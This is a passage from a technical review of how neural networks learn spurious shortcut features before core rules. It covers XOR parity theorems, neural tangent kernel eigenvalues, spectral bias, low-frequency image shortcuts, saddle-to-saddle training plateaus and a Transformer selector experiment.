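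The weights on x₃ grew, then shrank as the network learned XOR, but did not disappear. They shrank because learning XOR raises the margin in both groups, which at first reduces every example's contribution to the gradient by the same amount. The majority group has more examples, so its push towards x₃ weakens by more than the minority group's push against it.

Qiu and colleagues write the network's output as a core part plus a shortcut part and use a loss formula to find the size of shortcut part that gives the lowest loss. For a 10% minority, the best size is 2.2, the log-odds of the 90/10 split, when the core part is zero. As the core part grows, the best size falls towards half that value, 1.1, and stays there. They write that it goes to zero in the limit, but their formula gives half the log-odds for any large, finite core part. Keeping some of the shortcut lowers the training loss because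 it makes the network more confident on the majority group, which reduces that group's total loss by more than it raises the minority group's.

### Shortcuts of different complexity

The XOR theorem covers only a single-bit shortcut paired with a two-bit core rule. Qiu and colleagues had earlier varied the complexity of both in experiments. The shortcut and the core rule depended on separate sets of bits, and both were either parities or staircases. For staircases, they used only the sign of the sum. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on fresh examples, and measured how long a network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core rule on data where the shortcut was no help.

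The simpler the shortcut, the more it delayed learning of the core rule. According to Qiu and colleagues, this is because the network fits a simpler shortcut earlier, so the gradient towards the core rule drops earlier. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core rule caused a substantial delay.

Training time changed little with the strength of the correlation until the shortcut agreed with the label on about 80% of examples, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a shortcut's initial gradient exceeds that of the core rule only above some level of correlation. In the three-bit example with 100 bits, however, the pull towards x₃ exceeds the pull towards x₁ once x₃ agrees with the label in 54% of cases. Their slowdown formula is a simpler explanation. If training time is inversely proportional to 4m(1 − m), a shortcut that agrees with the label on 70% of examples multiplies it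 by 1.2, rising to 1.6 at 80%, 2.8 at 90% and 25 at 99%. On a graph, this curve would look flat and then steep, even though it has no threshold.

At 99% agreement, the networks still eventually learned the core rule perfectly. This is consistent with the XOR theorem, which assumes that the minority share shrinks as d grows and that training stops after a limited time. In the experiments the share is fixed, and for that case the simplified model also predicts that the core rule eventually outweighs the shortcut.

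The two papers differ more on whether learning happens in distinct stages. When Qiu and colleagues used a four-bit parity as the shortcut and a ten-bit parity as the core rule, the network matched the shortcut fully before it made any progress on the core rule, as the theorem describes. With a seven-term staircase as the shortcut and a 14-term staircase as the core rule, it learned both at once. A 14-term staircase contains simple terms, so the network can start on it immediately. A clear order therefore requires a large gap in difficulty between the shortcut and the easiest part of the core rule. Methods that use a half-trained network's mistakes to find the minority group depend on this gap. On a harder staircase task, two of these methods identified the group poorly, with an overlap score below 0.5 out of 1.

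Qiu and colleagues also found separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the core rule in networks trained on both parities and staircases. Their evidence from images is weaker. They took a network trained on Waterbirds and refitted its last layer twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. Predicting the bird relied on 135 hidden units and predicting the background relied on 72, with six in common. Two random selections of those sizes from the network's 1,622 active units would also share about six, so the small overlap does not show that training separated the features.

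Shortcut units are not always stable either. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked the units of an image network trained on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut. At a high learning rate, many units that responded mainly to colour early in training no longer did so at the end. In a smaller network, a single large gradient update could reset a unit's growing use of colour. These updates probably came from batches in which the network misclassified minority examples.

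The network retains more of the shortcut when the correlation is stronger. When a parity shortcut agreed with the label on 90% of examples, Qiu and colleagues could still read it from the hidden units long after the network had learned the core rule. At 60%, it faded as the core rule took over. The loss formula predicts a difference of this kind, since with a confident core part, the best size for the shortcut part is 1.1 at 90% agreement and 0.2 at 60%. LaBonte and Muthukumar present their work as support for the main findings of Qiu and colleagues, but their proof covers only the delay in learning the core rule. Both papers rely on experiments and simplified models for the separate subnetworks and the retained shortcut.

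Both also assume an endless supply of new examples, which matters for the conclusion that the core rule is only delayed. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many runs with a strong parity shortcut ended with a low correlation with the core rule, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A network can memorise a limited number of minority examples individually. Those examples then have large margins too, so little gradient remains for learning the rule.

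## How kernel eigenvalues and function frequency set learning speed

The calculations so far tracked individual weights. Tracking the network's outputs instead gives a separate learning speed for each part of the target, and works for images as well as bits.

### The neural tangent kernel

When a gradient step corrects a network's output on one example, it moves weights that also affect the output on other examples. The *neural tangent kernel* measures this side effect. For two inputs x and x′ it is

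K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of (slope of f(x) with respect to w) × (slope of f(x′) with respect to w).

If K(x, x′) is large, a step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. If K(x, x′) is zero, the output on x stays the same.

Suppose that the loss is half the squared error, added up over the training examples. Let e be the list of errors (target minus output), one per example. A gradient step changes each weight by η times a sum over the examples, in which each error multiplies the slope of that example's output. Multiplying these weight changes by the slopes of another output, and adding them up, gives the change in that output. For all the examples together the change is η·K·e, where K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of examples. The errors therefore follow the rule

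new e = e − η·K·e.

An *eigenvector* of K is a pattern of errors v that K only rescales, so that K·v = λ·v. The factor λ is the pattern's *eigenvalue*. If the errors follow this pattern, one step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, and t small steps multiply them by about e^(−ηλt). Any list of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, so for each eigenvector i,

error along vᵢ after t steps ≈ e^(−ηλᵢt) × initial error along vᵢ.

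This describes all of training if K does not change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

### Learning times a hundredfold apart

Take two training examples that the network treats almost as duplicates. The kernel value of each with itself is 5.05, and their value with each other is 4.95. If both errors have the same sign, correcting one example also corrects the other, and the eigenvalue is 5.05 + 4.95 = 10. If the errors have opposite signs, the two corrections nearly cancel, and the eigenvalue is 5.05 − 4.95 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives these times:

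| Error pattern | Eigenvalue | Steps to halve the error | Steps to reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | 10 | 7 | 46 |
| Opposite signs | 0.1 | 690 | 4,600 |

When the network has removed 99% of the same-sign error, more than 95% of the opposite-sign error remains. A higher learning rate shortens the time needed to reduce each error but leaves the ratio of the two times the same. Above a learning rate of 2/10 = 0.2, each step would overshoot and make the same-sign error grow. Even at 0.2, the opposite-sign error would take about 230 steps to fall to 1%.

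Large gaps between eigenvalues also occur with real data. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector was almost constant across the images. In their set-up, a network would therefore learn the right average output about 42 times faster than any distinction between digits.

The kernel's eigenvalues also set a learning speed for each order of interaction. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, considered inputs made of d independent random bits. For any fully connected network in the infinite-width limit, the kernel's eigenvectors are the parities of subsets of these bits, and a single bit counts as a parity of order one. The eigenvalue depends only on the order k, which is the number of bits in the subset, and for large d it shrinks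 roughly as d^(−k).

The eigenvalue of a parity is proportional to the sum of its squared pulls on all the weights. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 100 bits, the pulls calculated earlier give 0.5² = 0.25 for a single-bit rule and 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 for XOR. With a fixed kernel, the network would therefore learn the single-bit rule about 80 times faster. This ratio is much larger than the ratio between the pulls because a weak pull means both that the weights move slowly and that the output responds weakly when they do.

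### Spectral bias

In most networks, the kernel value is large for pairs of similar inputs. Error patterns that keep the same sign across neighbouring inputs, like the same-sign pattern above, then have large eigenvalues, while patterns that alternate between neighbours have small ones. The network therefore fits slowly varying components first, which is called spectral bias. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for very wide networks and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) studies how the strength of the bias depends on the activation function.

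The experiments came before most of this theory. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, each completing 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fit to the high-frequency waves more, which suggests that high-frequency functions need more precisely tuned weights.

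Rahaman and colleagues added wave-shaped noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise lowered the network's best accuracy on new images, but high-frequency noise hardly did, because the network fitted the true labels before it fitted that noise.

*Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) independently reported the same order. Xu, Zhang and colleagues followed up in *Frequency Principle* (2019) by testing larger image classifiers. They averaged each image's label with those of similar images to get the slowly varying part of the target, and treated the rest as the rapidly varying part. Error on the slowly varying part fell much faster in every network they tried, including VGG16, a deep network for photographs. Not all step-by-step methods follow this order. When they solved a physics equation with the Jacobi method, a standard numerical technique,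 the rapidly varying components converged first.

Xu and colleagues also showed how a limited sample can create a misleading simple pattern. They trained a network on the parity of ten bits, using 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The full parity function has no slowly varying component, but the sample had some by chance. The network failed on the remaining inputs, and Xu and colleagues argue that this happened because it fitted these chance patterns first.

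Both groups mostly used the Adam optimiser, whereas the exponential formula describes plain gradient descent. Their results therefore support the predicted order of learning but do not test the predicted rates. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still present the finding as a property of deep ReLU networks.

### Three meanings of frequency

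Spectral bias is easy to misread because "frequency" has at least three meanings in this literature.

- Function frequency is how fast the network's output changes as the input changes. Spectral bias concerns this meaning.
- Image frequency is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A clear sky has low image frequency, and fine fabric has high image frequency.
- Occurrence frequency is how often a pattern appears in the data, such as the share of waterbirds photographed against water.

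A rule can have a low frequency in one sense and a high frequency in another. For example, one rule could divide an image into a chessboard pattern, with one pixel per square, and subtract the total brightness of the black squares from that of the white ones. The result depends on the finest detail in the image, but its function frequency is low because it is a weighted sum of pixels. Another rule could measure the average brightness of the image in steps of 0.1% and check whether the number of steps is even. This rule uses the lowest image frequency, but its function frequency is very high because tiny changes in brightness flip the answer. Either rule could apply to 5% or 95% of the training images.

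Function frequency also depends on how the data are arranged in the input space. Rahaman and colleagues placed the same rapidly alternating signal along a circle and along flower-shaped curves with up to 20 petals. The network learned the signal's high-frequency components more easily on curves with more petals. A signal that alternates rapidly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the surrounding plane.

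### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks

Image frequency can still affect learning speed through the strength of the signal. In a linear network, K(x, x′) is proportional to the dot product of the pixel values of x and x′, so the eigenvalue of a linear rule grows with the square of its signal's typical size. Photographs vary much more in overall brightness and broad shading than in fine detail, so rules based on low image frequencies tend to have large eigenvalues.

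Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which the useful information is mostly fine texture. The tasks were classifying fabrics, ground surfaces and microscope images of colorectal tissue, and distinguishing real from AI-generated images. They used a discrete cosine transform to express each image as a sum of wave patterns, which they grouped into components of increasing frequency. The lowest component is the average level of each colour. They removed some of the lowest components from both the training and the test images, then trained a network from scratch.

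With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this raised accuracy on new images from the same source by up to 10%. On the ground surfaces, removing the average colour alone raised mean accuracy from 69.0% to 76.0% across six SGD settings, and from 69.7% to 76.1% across six Adam settings. On tissue images, the best setting raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals used for comparison, the gain was only 0.6%.

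This result is unusual for a shortcut because the low frequencies reduced accuracy even on data like the training data. Şirin and colleagues attribute the drop to background features such as shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but predict the class less well than texture does.

In a second test, they trained on complete images and removed one component at a time from the test images. For ground surfaces, removing the lowest component reduced accuracy by 28% at the full resolution of 224 × 224 pixels and by 47% at 56 × 56, where less fine detail is available. Some of this loss may have come from showing the network a kind of image it had never seen. The retraining experiment avoids that problem because its training and test images match. Reliance on low frequencies also made the networks vulnerable to artificial fog, which mainly alters those frequencies. Fog reduced accuracy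 by as much as 70%, and training without the lowest components recovered up to 40%.

The remedy improved results for 10 of the 12 combinations of four networks and three texture data sets. Both exceptions were vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches, on the fabric data. For satellite and galaxy images, where broad shapes matter too, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by about 1%.

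Results also varied among large pretrained networks whose weights stayed frozen while a new output layer learned to recognize ground surfaces. Accuracy rose by up to 1.5% for DINOv2, held steady at first for the larger DINOv3, and fell sharply for CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. CLIP's drop is hard to interpret because its frozen weights could not adapt to the altered images.

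Şirin and colleagues found that networks can rely more on low image frequencies than on more predictive detail. This fits the signal-strength explanation but does not test it directly, because the study measured networks after training and did not compute kernel eigenvalues.

### Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) connect eigenvalues to occurrence frequency. They model the training data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water. Cluster k makes up a share πₖ of the data, is centred at μₖ, and has variance σₖ² in every direction.

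They prove that, for a very wide linear network, each eigenvector corresponds to a linear rule, which weights the pixels along some direction in input space. The relevant directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σₖ πₖμₖμₖᵀ, which summarises where the centres lie and how much data each has. If aᵢ is the eigenvalue of this matrix for direction i, the kernel's eigenvalue is

λᵢ = Σₖ πₖσₖ² + aᵢ.

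The first term is the same for every direction. When the centres are at right angles to one another, aₖ is πₖ times the squared length of μₖ, so larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. For example, if every centre has length 1 and the variance is 0.05, a cluster with 47.5% of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.525 and one with 2.5% has an eigenvalue of 0.075. The network therefore learns the larger cluster's rule seven times faster.

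In data like Waterbirds, however, the largest clusters contain both the shortcut and the core feature, so cluster size alone does not favour the background over the bird. Applying the general formula to a small example shows that feature scale also matters. In this example, the background is +3 for water and −3 for land, and the bird is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The two agree in sign in 95% of images, and the clusters have no spread. The two values of a are then 9.8 and 0.17, and the rule that is learned faster gives the background about three times as much weight as the bird.

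When the network has fitted only this rule, it outputs +0.92 for a waterbird on water and +0.75 for a landbird on water, so it misclassifies the landbird. The rule that corrects this mistake takes about 56 times as long to learn. If the background signal were only as strong as the bird signal, the faster rule would weight the two signals equally and the output for a landbird on water would be zero. The early errors on the minority group therefore depend on both the 95% correlation and the stronger background signal.

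### Tests on nonlinear networks

Lim and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond linear networks. They split the output of a small convolutional ReLU network into one part per eigenvector and mapped the pixels that affected each part. The parts with large eigenvalues depended on the background in Waterbirds, and on a small corner patch in a digit dataset where the patch predicted the label. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in images of celebrity faces, these parts depended more on the background and the edges of the face than on the hair.

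They also defined a score for how easily a network can learn a given labelling of the images. They call it availability, a term from Hermann and colleagues, and compute it from the kernel at the network's current weights. The score is high when the labelling lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The table shows how much higher the shortcut labelling scored than the true one after 1,000 steps of training with the usual classification loss, over five runs.

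| Data set | Network | Shortcut score minus true-label score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with colour as the shortcut | Two-layer ReLU | 0.098 ± 0.013 |
| Digits with a patch as the shortcut | Two-layer ReLU | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| CelebA | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.020 ± 0.016 |
| Waterbirds | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.015 ± 0.045 |

The results for digits are more convincing. The shortcut labelling there was the colour or the patch itself, and enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its score. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues constructed the shortcut labelling from the trained network's most common prediction for each group. In Waterbirds, this labelling differs from the true labels only for waterbirds on land, which would make up only about six of the 500 random training images used to calculate each score. This small number helps explain why the uncertainty for Waterbirds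 is three times the difference, although training with squared error gave a clearer result of 0.018 ± 0.008.

In a task with cats and dogs where fur colour was the shortcut, the shortcut scored higher than the true labels both early and late in training for a ResNet-18 that started untrained. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, the true labels scored higher throughout. Eigenvalues depend on the network's starting weights as well as on the data, so a shortcut for one network may not be a shortcut for another.

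The other experiment used an untrained ResNet-18 and Waterbirds images with the birds shrunk by 40%. Labels based only on the background scored lower than the true labels, and the network learned them more slowly at first, but its predictions on new images ended up closer to the background labels. Lim and colleagues found that the network first classified every bird as a landbird, the more common class. This matches the nearly constant top eigenvector that Jacot and colleagues found for digits, and it supports the earlier suspicion that class imbalance explains some of the early errors on Waterbirds. The feature that a network learns first need not be the shortcut it relies on later. Lim and colleagues also derive a separate result about which features keep their influence after training.

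### Where the account stops

The exponential formula is exact only for squared error, very small steps and a fixed kernel. With logistic loss, the weighting of examples changes as their margins grow, so the learning speeds change too. The fixed kernel is the more serious restriction. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks with 500 and 10,000 units per layer, the kernel of the wider network had barely changed after 200 steps, but the kernel of the narrower one had grown noticeably. Growth by a common factor would only act like a higher learning rate, but practical networks also change their features, which changes the kernel's eigenvectors.

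A fixed kernel cannot reproduce several of the results described earlier. The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently of the others, so learning x₁ could not help a network learn x₁x₂, even though it does with staircase targets. Each error also falls fastest at the start, so the long flat period and sudden drop that Barak and colleagues saw with parities would not occur.

Fixed kernels also need far too much data to learn high-order interactions. Yang and Salman calculate that, for a 576-pixel image, about 5 × 10¹¹ independent patterns share the order-five eigenvalue. A fully connected network with a fixed kernel cannot favour one of these patterns until it has trained on a comparable number of examples, and ImageNet has about 15 million images. If a fully connected network learns a particular five-way interaction from so few images, its kernel must have changed during training.

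## Why training pauses and adds one component at a time

Networks that change their features during training often learn in stages, with long plateaus between sudden drops in the loss. The simplest network that does this has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so it multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by another. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but the two-layer network learns them in a different order.

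### Growth of one component

Start with a single input x that has a variance of 1, one hidden unit and the target s·x. If the unit's incoming weight is p and its outgoing weight is q, the network outputs a·x, where a = p·q. Half the squared error averages ½(s − a)². Gradient descent therefore changes p at the rate q(s − a) and q at the rate p(s − a), where time t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Weights that start equal stay equal, so a = p² and

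da/dt = 2p × p(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation and its solution for a starting value a₀:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)·e^(−2st)).

The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so neither can grow quickly while both are small. The solution is an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially at first, at the rate 2s, is steepest at a = s/2, and flattens as the error approaches zero. Rising from a small value ε to within ε of s takes time (1/s)·log(s/ε), so learning time is inversely proportional to s, apart from the logarithm.

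For a full network with many inputs and outputs, averaging the product of each output and each input over the data gives a table of correlations. A singular value decomposition splits this table into components. Each component links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its singular value s is the strength of the link. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the small starting weights line up with the components, each component follows the equation above independently of the others.

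Suppose a target has two components, with s = 4 and s = 1. Both start at a = 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Share of the component learned | Steps for s = 4 | Steps for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 235 |
| 50% | 104 | 345 |
| 90% | 131 | 455 |

The loss starts at ½(4² + 1²) = 8.5 and falls to 0.51 by step 140. Over the next 60 steps it falls only to 0.45, because the strong component is almost fully learned and the weak one has barely started. Making a₀ ten times smaller leaves the curves just as steep but delays the strong component by 29 steps and the weak one by 115, so the plateau between them gets longer.

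In a one-layer linear network, the factor a is missing and both components reach 90% at step 230, so the order in this example depends on having a second layer. This order also has a different cause from the eigenvalue order in the previous section. All the inputs here have the same variance, but the components differ in how strongly they relate to the target.

### Broad distinctions and temporary errors

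In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers applied these equations to a network that learns the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants has a larger singular value than the one between birds and fish, so the network learns it earlier. Between learning the first distinction and the second, its output for "a salmon can fly" rises well above zero and then falls again. The network is making a marginal prediction, because it has learned that the salmon is an animal and one of the two animals in the data can fly. A one-layer network never makes this temporary error, because each of its outputs moves steadily towards the correct value.

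Breadth affects learning speed only through the singular values. Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which the narrowest categories differ most sharply from one another, and there the network learns those categories faster. In a linear network, every component is a weighted sum of inputs and has an interaction order of one, so when a shortcut is learned first, the reason is its strong correlation with the target, not a simpler rule.

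### Saddle points as smaller networks

The plateau in the two-component example lies near the point where a is 4 for the strong component and 0 for the weak one. The gradient on the weak component's two weights is zero there, because each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor and both weights are zero. Increasing both weights together would lower the loss, so this point is a saddle point rather than a minimum. At this point the network computes the best function that a single hidden unit could provide.

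Zhang and colleagues extend this account to other architectures. Copying a hidden unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the original and the copy widens a network without changing the function it computes. They prove that if the narrow network's gradient is zero, the wider network's gradient is zero too. For many kinds of unit, adding one with zero weights also preserves both the function and the zero gradient. The best solutions of small networks therefore correspond to points in larger networks where the gradient is zero, usually saddle points.

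They also prove that units with identical weights receive identical gradients. Such units stay identical and act as one, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a whole stage of training. In *saddle-to-saddle* learning, the network gains only one or a few effective units as its weights leave one saddle, and the weights then approach the saddle of that slightly larger network. Each solution is therefore slightly more complex than the last, measured by the number of effective units.

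| Architecture | What one more effective unit adds | What separates the stages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | one component | data |
| Linear convolutional | one kernel, a small filter applied across the input | data |
| ReLU, fully connected | one kink, where the output changes slope | data (a conjecture) |
| Linear self-attention | one attention head | starting weights |
| Quadratic, with units that square their sums | one squared sum | starting weights |

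Linear self-attention simplifies the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words. Zhang and colleagues simulated these five architectures and a convolutional ReLU network. All six paused at a solution that one unit could express, then reached a solution that needed two units.

### What data and starting weights contribute

In linear networks, the stages are separate because the data's components differ in strength. All hidden units first grow towards the strongest component, because weights grow exponentially and at the highest rate in that direction. When those weights reach order 1, the weights in other directions are still of the order of ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is now the typical starting weight and s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. For s₁ = 4, s₂ = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.006. Small random weights therefore line up with the strongest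 component during the first stage, which partly justifies the assumption that weights are aligned with the components.

In linear self-attention, a head's output depends on a product of two sets of incoming weights, so a head with larger weights grows faster. A simple model is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head's weights. Its solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). A head that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a head that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.04. A small initial lead is therefore enough to separate the heads, even if the data give no reason to learn one thing before another.

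According to Zhang and colleagues, stages that come from the data produce low-rank weights, in which many units share a few patterns, while stages that come from the starting weights produce sparse weights, with a few large units and the rest near zero.

The distinction also leads to different predictions about plateaus, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations.

- Adding units had little effect on linear networks but shortened the plateaus in self-attention. With more heads, the largest starting values lie closer together.
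- Making the singular values equal removed every plateau in linear networks except the initial one. In self-attention, it only shortened them.
- Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, but with less distinct pauses.
- Linear networks that started with large weights containing only a few components skipped the initial plateau and paused later. Staged learning therefore does not require small weights, only a start close to the behaviour of a narrower network.

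One test trained networks with 1,000 hidden units and two outputs on pairs of handwritten digits, using real images. In both linear and ReLU networks, the loss dropped abruptly twice, as the first and then the second component of the incoming weights grew, while a third stayed near zero. The second plateau was longer for digits that are harder to tell apart. In the linear network, its length depends on a singular value that was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, so by the 1/s rule it should last nearly three times as long for 3 and 5. The observed durations only roughly matched the singular values. The typical starting weight was a millionth, far smaller than usual, which makes plateaus easier to see.

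The theory does not establish staged learning for every network. Its results on saddles and duplicate units hold at any depth, but its analysis of the path between saddles covers only two-layer networks and relies partly on heuristic arguments. Networks with tanh units, which are smooth and level off for large inputs, may not follow the pattern after the first drop in loss. Their weights line up early, as in a linear network, but tanh units with proportional weights do not act as a single unit. Large random starting weights generally prevent saddle-to-saddle learning. Having only one output also prevents it in a fully connected linear network, because a single hidden unit can express everything that such a network can compute.

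In earlier work, the same researchers linked saddles to shortcuts more directly. They studied deep linear networks that receive two types of input and found that training can pause at a saddle where the network uses only the type it learns faster.

### Several components can leave together

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) analyse how long a deep network stays near its first saddle, where its output is almost zero. They study networks with one output and smooth activation functions such as tanh, trained with squared error. The first r layers start with weights of small size ε, and the remaining layers start with weights of ordinary size.

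The escape time depends on Γ, which measures the first-order correlation between the inputs and the target. Γ is the Euclidean length of the vector whose i-th entry is the average of y·xᵢ over the data. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Layers with small starting weights | Escape time | Value of Γ × time for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | 1 |
| 2 | log(1/ε)/Γ | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/(ε·Γ) | 100 |
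| 4 | 1/(ε²·Γ) | 10,000 |

A chain of r equal weights explains the pattern. The gradient on each weight w contains the product of the other r − 1, so near zero

dw/dt ≈ Γ·w^(r−1).

With one small layer, w grows at a constant rate. With two, it grows exponentially, as in the linear example. With three, it follows the same kind of equation as the racing attention heads, and a small initial value causes a long delay. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the full network behaves like this chain until it escapes, because its activation functions are almost linear near zero and its small layers grow at similar rates. The total number of layers affects only the constants.

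The law applies only when Γ is greater than zero. In the three-bit example, the average of y·x₃ is 0.8, and the averages for x₁, x₂ and the irrelevant bits are all zero, so the first escape follows the shortcut alone. If x₃ were random, Γ would be zero and the law would give no escape time. A network might still leave the saddle, but through higher-order effects and on a different timescale.

A target may also contain several components with first-order correlations. Rawal and DeWeese studied targets built from several nonlinear features, each depending on one direction in the input. During the first escape, the network's correlations with these features grow together, in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs. Suppose the three-bit data had another shortcut, x₄, that agreed with the label in 70% of cases. The averages for x₃ and x₄ would be 0.8 and 0.4, so the network would leave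 the saddle with weights on them in a ratio of about two to one. It would start learning x₄ before it had finished learning x₃.

The components with s = 4 and s = 1 separated because they involved different patterns of outputs. With one output, the table of correlations has a single row, so it has only one singular value, however many features contribute to it. The contributions add as vectors, so they can cancel. When two equally strong features pointed in increasingly opposed directions, the escape took longer, as the formula predicts. Across 18 conditions, predictions based on Γ differed from the measured times by about 0.8% on average. Adding the features' strengths while ignoring their directions gave an average error of 49%.

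The law also held for images. Rawal and DeWeese calculated Γ from handwritten digits and from CIFAR-10 photographs, with both artificial targets and real class labels. They set the unknown constant from a single condition on the digits, then predicted escape times for the other conditions, including those on the photographs. The predictions remained accurate under ordinary gradient descent and small-batch SGD, although the theorem assumes infinitely small steps.

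Joint escape shows that a network can learn separate features in the same stage, but it does not rule out later stages. The theorem covers training only up to the first escape, and the unlearned part of the target may then produce new plateaus. The one-output ReLU network that Zhang and colleagues simulated paused between its first unit and its second. The staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues also have one output, and networks learn their terms in sequence. When the inputs are random bits, only the single-bit terms of such a target contribute to Γ, so a network can learn several of them together as it leaves the saddle and learn the interactions later.

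### Units, interaction order and frequency

Counting hidden units can separate stages that look the same by the other measures of simplicity. The components with s = 4 and s = 1 both have order one, and both vary as slowly as any linear function. But the network needs two hidden units to learn both, and it pauses between learning one component and the other.

The number of units needed to express a high-order interaction is a poor guide to how long gradient descent takes to find it. About k + 1 ReLU units with biases can compute the parity of k bits, because parity alternates between two values as the sum of the bits increases. Going from order two to order six therefore raises the count only from about three to about seven, but in the earlier calculation for 101 bits it made the initial gradient on the relevant weights thousands of times weaker.

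The count also depends on the architecture. A wave along a line needs about two ReLU kinks per cycle, so unit count and function frequency rise together. A network whose units compute sine waves can produce a wave of any frequency with one unit. In a quadratic network, two units can compute the XOR rule exactly, because

−x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)².

No number of quadratic units can compute x₃. Each unit squares a sum, which removes its sign, so the output stays the same when every input bit is flipped, but x₃ changes sign. Measured by the number of units required, the core rule is simpler than the shortcut in this architecture, even though it has a higher interaction order and a higher function frequency.

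In the ReLU version of the three-bit example, all three measures correctly predict that the network learns x₃ before XOR. But x₃ also has a strong first-order correlation with the target, and all the bits have the same scale. Without these conditions, the order of learning can change while the ranking by simplicity stays the same. A shortcut that is right only 51% of the time would still be simpler than XOR on every measure, but gradient descent would initially pull the network less strongly toward it than toward the bits in the XOR rule.

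## The order measured in image and language models

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether networks learn marginal prediction before conditional prediction, using an artificial task in which the best possible loss for each is known. Sahasrabudhe trained networks to output a four-character answer from a six-character string and a two-character selector.

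### The selector experiment

Each string has K possible answers, and the selector determines which one is correct. If K = 3, the string K7Q2XM might have the answers 4TRA, 9BZC and H0WE, and the selector 02 might pick out 9BZC. The string alone narrows the choice to K candidates. The same selector picks out a different answer for each string, so choosing among the candidates depends on the interaction between the string and the selector.

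The best a network can do using only the string is give each candidate a probability of 1/K. Its loss is then log K, which is 1.6 for K = 5 and 3.0 for K = 20. A network that also uses the selector can reduce the loss to zero. The marginal prediction is incomplete, but unlike the shortcut in the three-bit example, it does not favor a wrong answer for any minority group.

Sahasrabudhe used a small Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with four layers and about 600,000 weights. For values of K from 3 to 36, the loss fell to within a few per cent of log K in a few hundred steps. It stayed there, usually for thousands of steps, then dropped to almost zero. Early on the plateau, swapping the selectors between examples did not change the loss, so the network was not using them.

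The network improved on the strings together, as it would if one mechanism for reading the selector served all of them. With K = 20, it gave the correct answer 51% of the time at step 3,800, but only 1.5% of the 200 strings tested had at least 80% of their answers right. If it had been solving strings one at a time, about half of them would have passed that mark. The rise in the share of strings above 80% took about half as long as the wait before it.

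In the main runs there were 1,000 strings, so raising K also raised the number of training examples, D. To separate the two, Sahasrabudhe varied the number of strings and kept D fixed. With 10,000 examples, the loss took about 1,600 steps to fall to half of log K, whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it took about 3,950 steps. K therefore sets the height of the plateau but not its length. (Ambiguity is not what makes a mapping slow to learn either, since the reverse mapping from answer to string has none and took longer.)

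Much of the effect of the dataset size D is the time it takes to go through more data. At 128 examples per step, the wait was about 19 passes through the data for 3,000 examples and 31 passes for 36,000. Sahasrabudhe has no explanation for the extra passes.

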